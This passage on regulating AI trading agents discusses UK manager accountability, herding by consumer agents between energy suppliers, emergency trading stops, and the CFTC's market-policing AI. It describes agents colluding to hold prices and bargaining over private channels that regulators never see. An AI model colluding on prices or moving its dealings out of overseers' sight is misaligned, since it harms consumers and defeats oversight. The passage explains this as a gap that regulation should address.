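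The UK already makes named senior managers at financial firms answerable for their parts of the business, which gives them a personal reason to ask what their firm's agents are doing. This rule is less useful when agents from several firms cause damage together but each looks harmless by itself, because no manager can see the other firms' records.

Reid and colleagues imagine a market in which thousands of consumers' agents switch to an energy supplier after a small price cut. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all leave for the next supplier. Market-wide stops are meant for this situation. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction would slow the cycle, and a pause in trading would give people time to step in.

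An emergency trading stop responds to sudden price movements, which collusion tends not to cause. Sellers who collude to hold a price at $24 for a year would never trigger a stop designed for crashes. Regulators who want to protect against both crashes and collusion need a price benchmark as well as an emergency stop.

#### Regulators' own AI

The CFTC is also building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Such tools could compare millions of orders and messages, far more than the agency's staff could read. But if few traders were cheating, most of their alerts would be false alarms, so the agency would still need people to investigate the alerts.

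Better software also cannot search records that the agency does not receive. Exchanges send the CFTC their orders in a standard form, but no one sends it the messages of two agents that bargain over a private channel. Until a law required someone to keep those messages and hand them over, the CFTC's AI would have no more information about the deal than its human staff.
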